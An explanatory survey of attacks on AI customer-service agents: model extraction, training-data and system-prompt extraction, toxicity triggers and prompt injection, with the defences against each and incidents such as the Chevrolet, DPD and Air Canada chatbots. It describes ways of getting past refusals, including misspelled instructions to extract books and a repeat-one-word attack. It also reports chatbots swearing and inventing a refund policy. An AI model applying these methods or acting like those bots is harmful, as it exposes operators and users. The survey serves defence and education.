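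Hiding the confidence scores had forced Tramèr and colleagues to use roughly 20 to 100 times as many queries, but here it lowered the copies' accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. Labels were enough to teach the task because the attacker wasn't trying to recover exact parameters and started with a BERT model that already represented English well. Better public models make private ones easier to copy. A small network that had not been pretrained on large amounts of text scored only 58.9 when trained on the passage questions, although it reached 79.5 when trained on the target's answers to real questions. XLNet, a stronger public model than BERT, scored 89.2 with the same nonsense questions, which was higher than BERT's score.

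The copies matched their targets less closely on inputs unlike the task's normal ones. The passage model's copy had trained on nonsense questions, yet on new questions of that kind its agreement with the target was only 59.2. A customer would rarely notice the difference, but someone looking for strange inputs that fool the target might.

### Translation systems, and attacks prepared on a copy

In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) moved from laboratory targets to commercial ones. They sent about 4.5 million English sentences to the translation services of Google, Bing and Systran, and trained their own models on the German translations. The services returned only text, not probabilities.

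The researchers scored the results with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation matches a human one. On news text, the copy of Google scored 31.5 against the original's 32.0, the copy of Bing 32.4 against 32.9, and the copy of Systran 27.6 against 27.8. For Nepali to English, a copy of Google scored 22.0 against the original's 22.1. The researchers estimated that the data for the English–German models could cost as little as $10, excluding the computing needed to train them.

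The researchers measured agreement by scoring each copy's output against the original's instead of a human translation. The copies scored between 65.6 and 69.0. Two models trained on identical data from different random starting points scored 62.1 against each other, which suggests that imitation transfers some of a system's quirks as well as its skill. The comparison is rough because the 62.1 comes from a separate experiment on translating talks from German to English.

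Those shared habits are useful to an attacker. With the copy on his own computer, he can calculate how each word of an input affects the output, which he can't do through an interface that returns only text. Wallace and colleagues used this to find small changes to a sentence that made the copy mistranslate a chosen word, then tried them on the real services. Of the changes that worked on the copies, 22% also worked on Google, 12% on Bing and 23% on Systran. Changing a temperature from 100 to 102 degrees Fahrenheit made Google's German translation give 22 degrees Celsius.

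They also found that attacks could succeed without the copy. Attacks prepared on an ordinary translation model, which had not learned from Google's output, succeeded against Google 8.8% of the time, about half as often as attacks prepared on the copy.

*Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021) applied the same two steps, copying a model and then using the copy to find inputs that fool the original, to BERT classifiers of sentiment and topic. These are closer to the intent classifier in a virtual agent. An attacker with a good copy of an abuse filter can test thousands of wordings on the copy and send only the few that pass, so the operator's logs contain very little of the search.

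A copy can also help with attacks on privacy. Tramèr and colleagues copied a face-recognition model with 41,216 queries and used the copy to reconstruct recognisable images of all 40 people in its training data. They estimated that reconstructing the images directly through the interface would have taken about 800,000 queries.

### The last layer of a commercial language model

By 2023 the providers of large language models had stopped publishing the size of their models. Carlini and colleagues showed that attackers could still work it out through some interfaces. Like some earlier attacks, theirs recovered a model's parameters, but only those of one layer.

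At each step, a language model first computes a list of *h* numbers, its hidden state. The last layer then turns these into one score for each token in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has *l* tokens, the layer is a table **W** with *l* rows and *h* columns, and the scores for a prompt *p* are

**z** = **W** · **g**(*p*)

where **g**(*p*) is the hidden state. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. GPT-4's has about 100,000 tokens, while the open LLaMA models have hidden widths between 4,096 and 8,192. The long list of scores therefore contains at most *h* independent pieces of information.

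A toy model with three tokens and a hidden width of 1 shows how an attacker can use this. Let **W** be (1, 2, −1). If one prompt produces the hidden value 2 and another produces −3, the scores are (2, 4, −2) and (−3, −6, 3). Each list is a multiple of the other, so the attacker can tell that the width is 1 and that the layer's entries have the proportions 1 : 2 : −1. The attacker can't learn their scale, because a model with **W** = (2, 4, −2) and hidden values half as large would give the same scores.

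With a real model, the attacker collects more than *h* lists of scores from different prompts and arranges them as the columns of a matrix. The number of independent columns, called the matrix's rank, rises with each new list but stops rising at *h*. Rounding errors obscure this limit, so Carlini and colleagues computed the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looked for a sharp drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came within one position of the correct width.

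The same calculation gives the attacker **W** · **G**, the last layer with its columns mixed by an unknown *h*-by-*h* matrix **G**. This matrix leaves an ambiguity like that of the unknown scale in the toy model. Carlini and colleagues proved that no number of queries can remove it completely, because different sets of parameters produce identical outputs.

No provider the researchers knew of returned the scores for all tokens. OpenAI's interface gave the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but its logit bias setting let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens before the model picked one. The attacker added a large bias to four tokens, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that normally ranked first. Subtracting the bias and the normally top-ranked token's log-probability from each boosted token's log-probability gave its score relative to that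 top-ranked token. Repeating this across the vocabulary recovered the full list.

OpenAI gave permission for tests on five of its models. The costs were as follows.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost to find the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
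| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Extracting the last layers of ada and babbage cost under $20 in total. The paper's headline estimate of under $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo applies to the instruct version. Carlini and colleagues write at one point that the layer attack worked on all five models, but according to their results table they did not run it on the last three. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the gpt-3.5 models. The researchers later deleted the data.

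OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers estimated that forbidding users to combine logit bias with log-probabilities would make the attack about ten times as expensive. The attack would still be possible, because an attacker can adjust the bias until the model outputs a different token and infer the scores from that adjustment.

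Most of each model stayed secret. In LLaMA 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 4,096, the last layer holds about 131 million of the 7 billion parameters, or 2%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers and no immediate practical use for what they had taken. A customer could not have run the attack through a shop's chat window, because it offers neither log-probabilities nor logit bias.

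### Copying the model behind document search

Many virtual agents search their retrieval store with a second model, called an embedding model. It turns each text into a list of numbers, so the software can find documents whose numbers are close to those of the customer's question. Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, copied the leading embedding models of OpenAI and Cohere.

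Researchers trained versions of BERT to reproduce the outputs of OpenAI's and Cohere's embedding models for 8.7 million search queries and passages. Collecting the outputs cost about $88 for OpenAI and $68 for Cohere. Training the larger version of BERT took 268 hours on one rented graphics processor and cost about $198, so each copy cost under $300. An embedding interface reveals more per query than a classifier does, because it returns at least a thousand precise numbers, whereas a classifier may return only a single label.

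These copies matched the originals on some tests but not on others. The table shows the average quality of the top ten search results, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test | Cohere original | Cohere copy | OpenAI original | OpenAI copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of text as in training | 71.1 | 71.8 | 71.7 | 68.8 |
| Other subjects and sources | 52.8 | 47.1 | 52.5 | 46.7 |

The Cohere copy was as good as the original on familiar text, but both copies scored about 11% lower on unfamiliar text. The Cohere copy lost much less, scoring 51.9, when it encoded only the questions and searched passages that the original had already encoded.

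Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere's model was easier to copy because it was a version of BERT, which they inferred from a text-processing component that Cohere had published. Cohere had also published its model's outputs for several large data sets, and an attacker could use these outputs without paying for any queries.

For a virtual agent's operator, the main danger is probably to the retrieval store. Tamber and colleagues point out that an attacker could use a copied embedding model to write passages that rank higher in search results than they should, though they did not test this. If it works, someone who can get a document into an operator's store could check in advance which customer questions would retrieve it.

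### Monitoring, noise and watermarks

Krishna and colleagues tested a form of query monitoring on their own attack. They trained a classifier to tell genuine inputs from nonsense, so that the service could give random answers to the nonsense. The classifier was right 99.3% of the time on pairs of sentences and 98.8% on questions about passages, in tests where half the inputs were genuine.

Real traffic would be less evenly divided. If one message in 1,000 came from an attacker, and the classifier made mistakes equally often on both kinds of message, about seven in every eight messages it flagged would be innocent. An operator could reduce the share of false alarms by judging accounts on many messages instead of one, but an attacker can open more accounts.

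The bigger weakness is that the attacker can send realistic messages instead of nonsense. Krishna and colleagues recommend the method only for tasks where realistic inputs are hard to collect, but anyone can write a plausible message to a bank. In a related defence, similar to the "not trained" reply of older chatbots, the researchers trained a model to mark questions as unanswerable. It marked 79% of the questions made from Wikipedia text this way. The attacker got fewer useful answers but could see which ones to discard.

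Wallace and colleagues tried to make copies of a translation system worse by altering its output. For each sentence, their system generated 100 alternative translations, discarded those too far from its first choice, and returned the one most likely to push an imitator's training in the wrong direction. In one setting, the copy's BLEU score fell from 34.5 to 32.7, while the original's fell from 34.6 to 33.8. The original lost almost half as much quality as the copy, and the defense required extra computation. At the strongest setting, the share of attacks that transferred from the copy to the original fell from 38% to 27%.

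A provider can also add random noise to its scores. Carlini and colleagues note that enough noise would stop their attack but could make the model less useful. Noise in the scores doesn't protect a service if an imitator can make use of its text answers alone.

Watermarking is meant to help a service prove that its model was copied, not to prevent the copying. The service deliberately gives wrong answers to a small random share of queries and records them. If a suspect model later gives the same wrong answers, it probably learned them from the service. Krishna and colleagues marked 0.1% of queries, which would be about 390 of the 392,702 in the sentence-pair task. A copy trained in the usual way repeated 53% of the planted answers, and one trained for longer repeated 87%, compared with 3% for a copy of an unmarked service. The planted answers barely affected the copy's accuracy.

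This is strong evidence if the owner can query the suspect model, but the owner can't test a copy that the attacker keeps private. An attacker who expects a watermark can also make the copy answer at random whenever it receives one of the queries used to build it, or use new queries to make a second copy from the first. The method also gives honest users some wrong answers. One in 1,000 may be tolerable in a translation service, but a bank would find it hard to justify misdirecting customers who report stolen cards.

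### What an operator with a small classifier still risks

Many operators still use a small fine-tuned model to sort messages or screen them for abuse, sometimes before passing them to an LLM. The most relevant experiments date from 2019 to 2021, so any estimate of today's risk is partly guesswork. Attackers can now start from better public models, and the results with XLNet suggest that this helps them.

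Hiding confidence scores from chat users is sensible and has no downside, but each scripted reply still shows which purpose the classifier chose. Labels alone were nearly as good as scores for copying a BERT model. The sentiment copy with 89.6% accuracy needed about 6,700 queries, which one account could send in under 19 hours at one message every ten seconds. Copying a classifier with dozens of purposes would presumably take more queries, and a limit on messages per account would slow an attacker.

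Losing the classifier itself probably matters less than it did in 2019. A rival can now ask an LLM to label messages, and the large copying campaigns of recent years have targeted LLM providers. The exception is a classifier trained on data that a rival can't easily get, such as a bank's record of which messages turned out to be fraudulent.

Evasion is the more serious risk, because an attacker can use a rough copy of a fraud or abuse filter to find messages that get past it. *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (2021) found that copying a BERT-based service can also make it easier to infer private attributes, so it is best to remove customers' personal details before training. If a message only has to pass the classifier to trigger a payment or a password reset, the operator is relying on the model staying secret, and an attacker may be able to copy it for less than $100 in queries. An identity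 check in ordinary program code still works after someone has copied the model.

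## Recovering training data and private instructions, 2020 to 2026

Some attackers want particular text, such as a customer's address or the operator's instructions, rather than a copy of the model. That text can be in three places, which reports that a chatbot has "leaked its training data" often confuse. It may be in the model's weights (its parameters) because the model was trained on it. It may be in the system prompt, which the software sends to the model with every message. Or it may be in the retrieval store or a customer database, from which the software fetches it during the conversation. An operator can quickly delete a document from a store, but the only sure way to remove a passage from the weights is to retrain the model without it.

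### How text gets into the weights

Training adjusts a language model's weights to give each next token of the training text a higher probability. A model with a general grasp of English can predict the last word of "thank you very much", but it can predict a random serial number only if its weights store the number in some form. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) calls this storage memorisation and distinguishes it from extraction, in which the model reproduces the stored text, so a model may memorise a passage that nobody manages to extract.

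Language models are much more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed this with GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. One page listed links to Reddit discussions, some of them hundreds of times. The largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, could reproduce every tested link that occurred at least 33 times. A version with 345 million parameters reproduced about half of those links, and the smallest version reproduced none.

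OpenAI had removed duplicate pages before training, but this did not remove text that repeated within a page. The researchers also extracted a random 87-character string that occurred ten times, all on one page. An email signature or account number can easily repeat that often in a long thread.

### 604 passages from GPT-2

To find memorised text without seeing the training data, Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2 and looked for those that the model had found suspiciously easy to predict. They started a third of the samples from nothing, another third with extra randomness in the first 20 tokens, and the rest from a few words of web text. Their basic measure was perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens to which the model gave the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is

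exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

If every token had a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2. If every token had a probability of 1%, it is 100.

Low perplexity alone is a poor sign of memorisation, because a model also gives low perplexity to a phrase repeated over and over. When the researchers used perplexity to pick from samples generated without a prompt, only 9% of their picks were training text. They therefore compared perplexity with how much zlib, an ordinary compression program, could shrink the same text. Zlib shrinks a repeated phrase to almost nothing but barely shrinks a random web address, so a text with low perplexity that zlib can barely shrink was probably memorised. When they used this method to pick from samples prompted with web text, 67% of their picks were training text.

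The researchers checked 1,800 candidate passages by searching the web for exact matches, and OpenAI compared the same passages with its training data. They confirmed that 604 different passages came from the training data. Sixteen contained contact details of private individuals, and one included a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. That person had published the details as the contact for a software project, but doing so does not imply consent for a chatbot to give them to strangers. Some of the extracted text had disappeared from the web.

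*A Survey on ChatGPT* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports that attackers can recover up to 67% of GPT-2's training text. This appears to misread the 67% above, which is the share of candidates that turned out to be training text under the best method. The attack recovered only about 0.00001% of the training set, according to *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023). This underestimates how much GPT-2 had memorised, because people had to check every candidate by hand.

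### What chat training had hidden

Nasr and colleagues automated the checking by merging four public collections of web text into a 9-terabyte data set and indexing it so that a program could look up any string quickly. An output counted as memorised if at least 50 tokens in a row (about 37 words) matched the data set exactly. They chose 50 after comparing news articles newer than the training data with one another. Apart from quotations, no two articles shared more than 25 tokens in a row, and the researchers doubled that number to be safe.

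OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues text instead of chatting, copied at least 0.85% of its output from the web data when prompted with short excerpts from Wikipedia. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model then behind ChatGPT, the figure was 0.02%, which looked like a great improvement in privacy.

Chat models rarely repeated their training data mostly because of the chat format and alignment, the training that makes a model behave as a helpful assistant. A chat model's reply begins after a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so a user can't simply make it continue from the middle of a sentence. Alignment also makes the model more likely to answer or decline a request than to continue the text word for word. Any training data the model has memorized is still in its weights.

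The researchers got past both by asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word endlessly. After a few hundred repetitions, it often drifted into unrelated text, some of which came straight from its training data. They collected more than 10,000 different memorised passages for about $200. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorised personal information. If someone had done this through a shop's chatbot, the shop would have paid the $200.

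Nasr and colleagues then took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and gave the chat model all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed 3.5% of the passages exactly. The instruct model, which had less chat training, completed 75%. A provider that tested only the chat model, with ordinary prompts, would have missed almost all of this memorisation.

The reason repetition has this effect is less certain. The attack worked only with single-token words. Nasr and colleagues suspect that a long run of one token affects the model much like the marker that separates documents in training, after which the model starts a new text. They found some support for this in LLaMA 7B, which also drifts when it repeats a token, although LLaMA did not produce training data.

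The count of 10,000 is probably too low. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 of them, whereas the automatic check had found 70. Their suggestion that ChatGPT had memorised a gigabyte or more of text is much less certain, because they assumed that further queries would keep producing new passages at the rate seen in a different model, GPT-Neo.

### Books from the chatbots of 2025

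Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the flaw on 30 August 2023, gave it 90 days to respond, and thanked it for helping to mitigate the flaw. The attack did not work on any other commercial model they tried. Providers have also trained their models to decline requests for copyrighted text, and they filter some replies before users see them.

These measures were only partly effective in August and September 2025, when Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They supplied the opening words of a book, asked for the continuation, and kept asking for more. If a model declined, they sent randomly misspelled and reordered versions of the first instruction until one worked. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

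| Model | Altered instructions sent | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

Each figure comes from a single run, and the settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. The figures are also close to the worst case. The researchers mostly chose books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised heavily, and most of their experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. When they checked again in December 2025, the method still worked on some of the systems. The results may not carry over to the newer models that providers have released since.

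Some evidence from newer models comes from software testing. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair faulty programs, after finding that leading models could reproduce the reference solutions almost word for word.

### How long a match has to be

In 2026, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book after fine-tuning on other books. Cooper argues that the method behind this figure is invalid. For each excerpt, the researchers gave the model a detailed summary about half the excerpt's length and collected 100 attempts at rewriting the excerpt. They counted every run of five matching words anywhere in the book. A book of 300 excerpts produces 30,000 attempts, or about 100 times the book's length, so many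 short matches could be coincidence or come from the summary.

Cooper accepts that some of the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction, and he thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal much more memorised text. He isn't neutral, since he helped write the Nasr and Ahmed papers, which use stricter standards. A measurement does support him on short matches, though.

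In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2, whose training data are public. They prompted it with the beginnings of Wikipedia passages from its training data and of comparable passages it could not have seen. It reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the unseen ones. About a quarter of the apparent ten-token extractions were therefore just predictable text.

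They turned this comparison into a test. Take *N* passages from outside the training set, measure how probable the model makes each one, and do the same for the suspect passage. If *c* of the outside passages score at least as high as the suspect, then

*p* = (1 + *c*)/(*N* + 1)

If four of 999 outside passages score at least as high, *p* is 0.005. A score this high would be rare for a passage the model had never seen, provided the outside passages are comparable. An operator that has fine-tuned a model on customers' messages could run this test with similar messages it kept out of the training set.

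The test can also detect memorised text that nobody could realistically extract. For Llama 3.1 70B and some books, a 50-token passage counted as memorised even when the chance of generating it was as low as 10⁻²⁷, which corresponds to an average probability of 29% per token. At 99% per token, the model would produce the whole passage about 60% of the time. This is one reason estimates of memorisation vary so widely. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites a range from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences and warns that failure to extract a text does not prove that the model hasn't memorised it.

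### Keeping text out of the weights

Repetition drives memorisation, but removing duplicates from training data has had only modest effects so far. Nasr and colleagues compared versions of the Pythia model trained with and without duplicate documents. For the smaller model, removing duplicates lowered the estimated number of memorised sequences from 4.37 million to 4.15 million. For the larger one, it made practically no difference. The researchers attribute this to comparing whole documents, which misses paragraphs repeated across different ones. Removing repeated passages would probably work better, but a model could still memorise a string that occurs only a few times.

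Differential privacy does give a guarantee, because it limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let *D* and *D*′ be two data sets that differ in a single record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible resulting models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

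If the record is one customer's message, δ is negligible and ε is 0.1, including the message can raise the probability of any outcome, such as an attacker extracting it, by at most about 11%. With ε at 5, the probability could rise 148-fold, so the guarantee is very weak. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by capping each record's influence on every training step and adding random noise.

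Differentially private training adds noise that hides details found in only a few records. This protects a phone number, for example, but makes the model worse at answering rare questions. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2020 that the method also lengthens training, and that the leading language models of the time did not use it.

Developers must also decide what counts as one record. If each web page is a record and someone's phone number appears on five pages, the factor e^ε becomes e^(5ε), which for ε = 1 is an increase from 2.7 to 148. An operator with customer accounts can avoid this by treating everything from one customer as a single record, but nobody knows which pages on the open web concern the same person. Removing personal details before fine-tuning, or not fine-tuning on conversations at all, is simpler still.

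### The system prompt

The system prompt is much easier to recover than training data because it is already in the model's input. A capable model can repeat almost any text it has just received, and often the only safeguard is an instruction not to. In February 2023, Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, got Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to print its instructions, which included its internal name, Sydney. Microsoft confirmed that the instructions were genuine.

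The success rate of a single attempt understates the risk. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. At 2% per attempt, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success. One success is enough because the operator normally uses the same prompt for every customer. The attacker can check the result by asking again in new conversations, since invented instructions will probably be worded differently each time.

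Security specialists disagree about how much harm a leaked system prompt does. OWASP lists system-prompt leakage as a risk for LLM applications, but holds that operators should not treat the prompt as a secret. On this view, the real mistake is putting a password in the prompt or relying on the prompt to enforce permissions. A patient user can work out many of the prompt's rules anyway by seeing which requests the agent refuses.

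People who want to protect prompts reply that a good one can take weeks of testing, and that a competitor could copy it in seconds. The exact wording of a rule can also help an attacker find a request that the rule doesn't cover, and the names of an agent's tools show what to target.

The damage from a leak depends largely on what the prompt contains. An attacker who reads the mock bank prompt from Li and colleagues' voice-agent test learns that a money-transfer function exists, but can't use it if the bank's software requires proof of identity. But an unadvertised discount code in a prompt can be used as soon as it leaks. It is safest to write the prompt assuming customers will read it. Telling the model to keep the prompt confidential may discourage casual users, but it doesn't protect a password. Hidden reasoning can also leak, though it mainly interests people who want to train a copy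 of the model.

### Documents and customer records

The retrieval store has a similar weakness, because the model can quote any passage that the search returns. If the search covers staff documents as well as public ones, a customer may receive an internal price list by asking a question that resembles its contents. This leak requires no attack on the model, although such documents can also carry planted instructions.

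The remedy is to check permissions before the search, so that the software searches only documents the customer is allowed to read. Customer records need the same check. The query layer that Li and colleagues put in front of their databases cut privacy leaks to zero. They did not test document search, but the same reasoning should apply there. Permissions cannot be checked this way for text stored in the model's weights, because all users share the same parameters.

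A chatbot can also expose its users' data through flaws outside the model. In June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined McHire, a recruitment service that most McDonald's franchisees use. Applicants give their contact details and preferred shifts to Olivia, a chatbot run by Paradox.ai. According to *Would you like an IDOR with that?* on ian.sh, the researchers first tried prompt injection on Olivia, but it failed, apparently because the bot could give only preset replies.

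They then found a sign-in page for Paradox.ai's staff, where "123456" worked as both the username and the password. This made them administrators of a test restaurant, whose account had been unused since 2019, according to Claremont Graduate University (2025). The test restaurant had no real applicants. But their browser requested an application from the server by number, and when they changed the number, they received another person's name, contact details and application history, along with a token that would have let them sign in as that person. The server had evidently not checked whether their account was entitled to the record, a flaw known as an insecure direct object reference, the "IDOR" of their title.

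Carroll and Curry write that the flaw exposed the data of more than 64 million applicants. Their own application was numbered about 64,185,742, so the figure seems to be based on the assumption that the numbers were consecutive and that nobody had applied twice. The figure covers all the data they could have reached, but McDonald's said they had viewed only five records, according to Communications of the ACM. They notified both companies on 30 June, and the password stopped working in under two hours. Paradox.ai said that the problem did not affect its other customers, although Krebs on Security (2025) reports separate security breaches involving its employees in Vietnam.

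A stronger password would have kept these two researchers out, but any franchisee with a genuine account could still have read other restaurants' applications. Retraining the chatbot or rewriting its prompt would not have helped. To prevent such access, the server has to check every time that the account is allowed to see the requested record, whether the request comes from a browser or a chatbot.

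## Getting an agent to break its rules, 2019 to 2026

A server can block access to a record, but many of an agent's rules, such as not insulting customers or not offering discounts the company doesn't give, exist only as instructions in its system prompt or as behavior learned in training. Evasion attacks target these rules and the filters meant to enforce them. They don't change the model, so the attacker has to start again in each new conversation.

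### Trigger phrases and abusive replies

Before ChatGPT, much of the research on chatbots concerned one rule, that they should not be abusive. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short strings of tokens that would make GPT-2 write racist text whatever else was in its input. Their program started with a meaningless string *t* and kept replacing tokens as long as this raised the score

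*f*(*t*) = Σ ln P(*y*ᵢ | *t*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over every token *y*ᵢ in a set of abusive texts, so a higher score means the model is more likely to write those texts after reading the string. The search needs access to the model's internals, which a shop's customer doesn't have, but strings found on one version of GPT-2 also worked on a larger one.

The strings are gibberish because the score does not depend on whether they make sense. Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, measured the strings' perplexity at about ten million, compared with 39 for ordinary chatbot conversation. An operator could block them by rejecting any message to which a language model assigns an extremely low probability.

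Mehrabi and colleagues therefore built an attack that reads like conversation. They took single-word triggers from the same kind of search and had a chatbot write several messages that included them and fitted the conversation so far. A program then chose one to send. This lowered the perplexity to about 160, at which a filter would struggle to tell the messages from a real customer's typing errors.

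They tested the attack on the third turn of 100 conversations between copies of DialoGPT, a small public chatbot. Human raters judged about 20% of the replies that followed to be toxic. The attack worked best when the program sent the most abusive of its candidate messages and worst when it sent the mildest. The attack is "imperceptible" only in that its messages are fluent, and an ordinary abuse filter on user input might well catch the strongest version.

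Human attackers write naturally without such a program, but they cost more. For *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (2021), researchers at Facebook paid crowdworkers to try to draw unsafe replies from chatbots. They used the nearly 5,800 resulting conversations to train a classifier that checks the bot's draft replies. When the classifier flags a draft, the bot instead proposes a new subject, chosen at random from 1,087 safe ones. This stops almost every abusive reply that the classifier recognises, but it would also change the subject on a customer who is angry about a lost parcel.

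Mehrabi and colleagues designed a defence to keep the conversation on topic. It first finds the word in the draft reply that made a classifier label the reply toxic, then the word in the user's message that contributed most to that word. It hides the user's word from the chatbot and generates a new reply, repeating the process if the result is still toxic. Hiding one word was usually enough. Raters found the resulting replies more relevant than replies that changed the subject.

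The defence stopped every attack according to its built-in classifier, but that classifier also had to approve each reply before the bot sent it. The researchers also ran one round of the defence on GPT-2 with 100,000 prompts known to provoke toxic text. Toxic outputs fell by 81% according to the built-in classifier, but by 31% and 23% according to two classifiers the defence did not use. When the researchers attacked DialoGPT by hand, one round of the defence removed 70% of the toxic replies.

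### Rules, messages and documents in one input

Companies that used LLMs to serve customers needed agents to follow far more rules than "don't be abusive", and many of the new rules were specific to each company. For example, whether a refund offer breaks a rule depends on the company's policy and on what the customer bought. Refund offers are polite and usually harmless, so a general toxicity classifier can't identify the ones that break a rule.

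An agent also receives its rules in the same input as the customer's words and any documents it has fetched, a weakness that NIST's taxonomy compares to SQL injection. Programmers solved SQL injection by sending the customer's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats it as a command. LLMs have no equivalent separation, and an agent can't ignore all instructions from customers, because honest customers also give instructions, such as asking for a shorter answer or a reply in Spanish.

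Providers mark which part of the input came from whom and train the model to prioritize some sources over others. OpenAI described one such scheme in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), in which the provider's and operator's rules outrank the user's requests, and text from web pages or tools ranks lowest. The model learns from examples in which these sources conflict. This training makes the model more likely to rank instructions correctly but doesn't guarantee it. If a model ranks its instructions correctly in 99.9% of hostile messages, an agent that receives 10,000 of them will still break its rules about ten times.

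### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which the user types the hostile instruction, from indirect prompt injection, in which the model reads the instruction later in a document or tool output. A direct attacker sees each reply and can adjust the next message. But the operator can block the attacker's account or connection, and the attacker starts with only a customer's permissions.

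An indirect attacker need not take part in the conversation at all. He might put an instruction in a product review, or in a file attached to a support request, and wait for somebody's agent to open it. If that somebody is an employee whose assistant can read every customer's file, the planted text may get the use of the employee's permissions. The customer or employee who is talking to the agent is then a victim, and blocking their account would achieve nothing. (A document can also mislead an agent with false facts and no instruction.)

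Recent models resist planted instructions much better than early ones did. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, described a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed to make an email assistant reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a prompt that prohibited it from disclosing credentials, running commands or sending data elsewhere at an email's request.

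The 6,000 failures would put the success rate below 0.05% with 95% confidence if the attempts had been independent and equally strong. They were probably neither, since many people try the same well-known tricks and a skilled attacker learns from each failure. The challenge cost its organiser $500 in tokens, about eight cents per attempt, and the volume of email led Google to suspend the assistant's account. Willison thinks the providers' training has made injection much harder, but he still advises against deploying an agent if a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

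### A one-dollar car, a rude poem and a bereavement fare

The best-known cases of evasion are direct and were meant as jokes. In December 2023, visitors discovered that the sales chatbot of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealership, ran on ChatGPT and would do unrelated work such as writing code. Chris Bakke, a technology executive, gave it new rules for answering customers, then offered one dollar for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, which sells for more than $50,000. The bot accepted and called the offer legally binding.

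Bakke's post about it drew millions of views. No report shows that he got the car or tried to enforce the deal. The chatbot went offline, and the dealership received a lot of unwanted publicity. Aharon Horwitz, head of Fullpath, which supplied the bot, told Business Insider that normal shoppers did not behave like this.

The parcel company DPD had a similar experience in Britain in January 2024. Ashley Beauchamp, a musician looking for a missing parcel, could not get useful information or a telephone number from its chatbot. He asked it for a poem about a useless chatbot, then got it to swear and to call DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. DPD told the BBC that an error had occurred after a system update the day before, and it immediately switched off the AI part of the chat. It published no estimate of the cost. Beauchamp got most of these responses simply by asking, so the problem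 was as much a lack of rules as a failure to follow them.

Neither company had to pay the person who embarrassed it, but Air Canada had to pay a customer who had not attacked its chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days after the ticket was issued. Air Canada's actual policy ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

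In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly made an inaccurate statement, and that Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. The tribunal rejected what it understood to be an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

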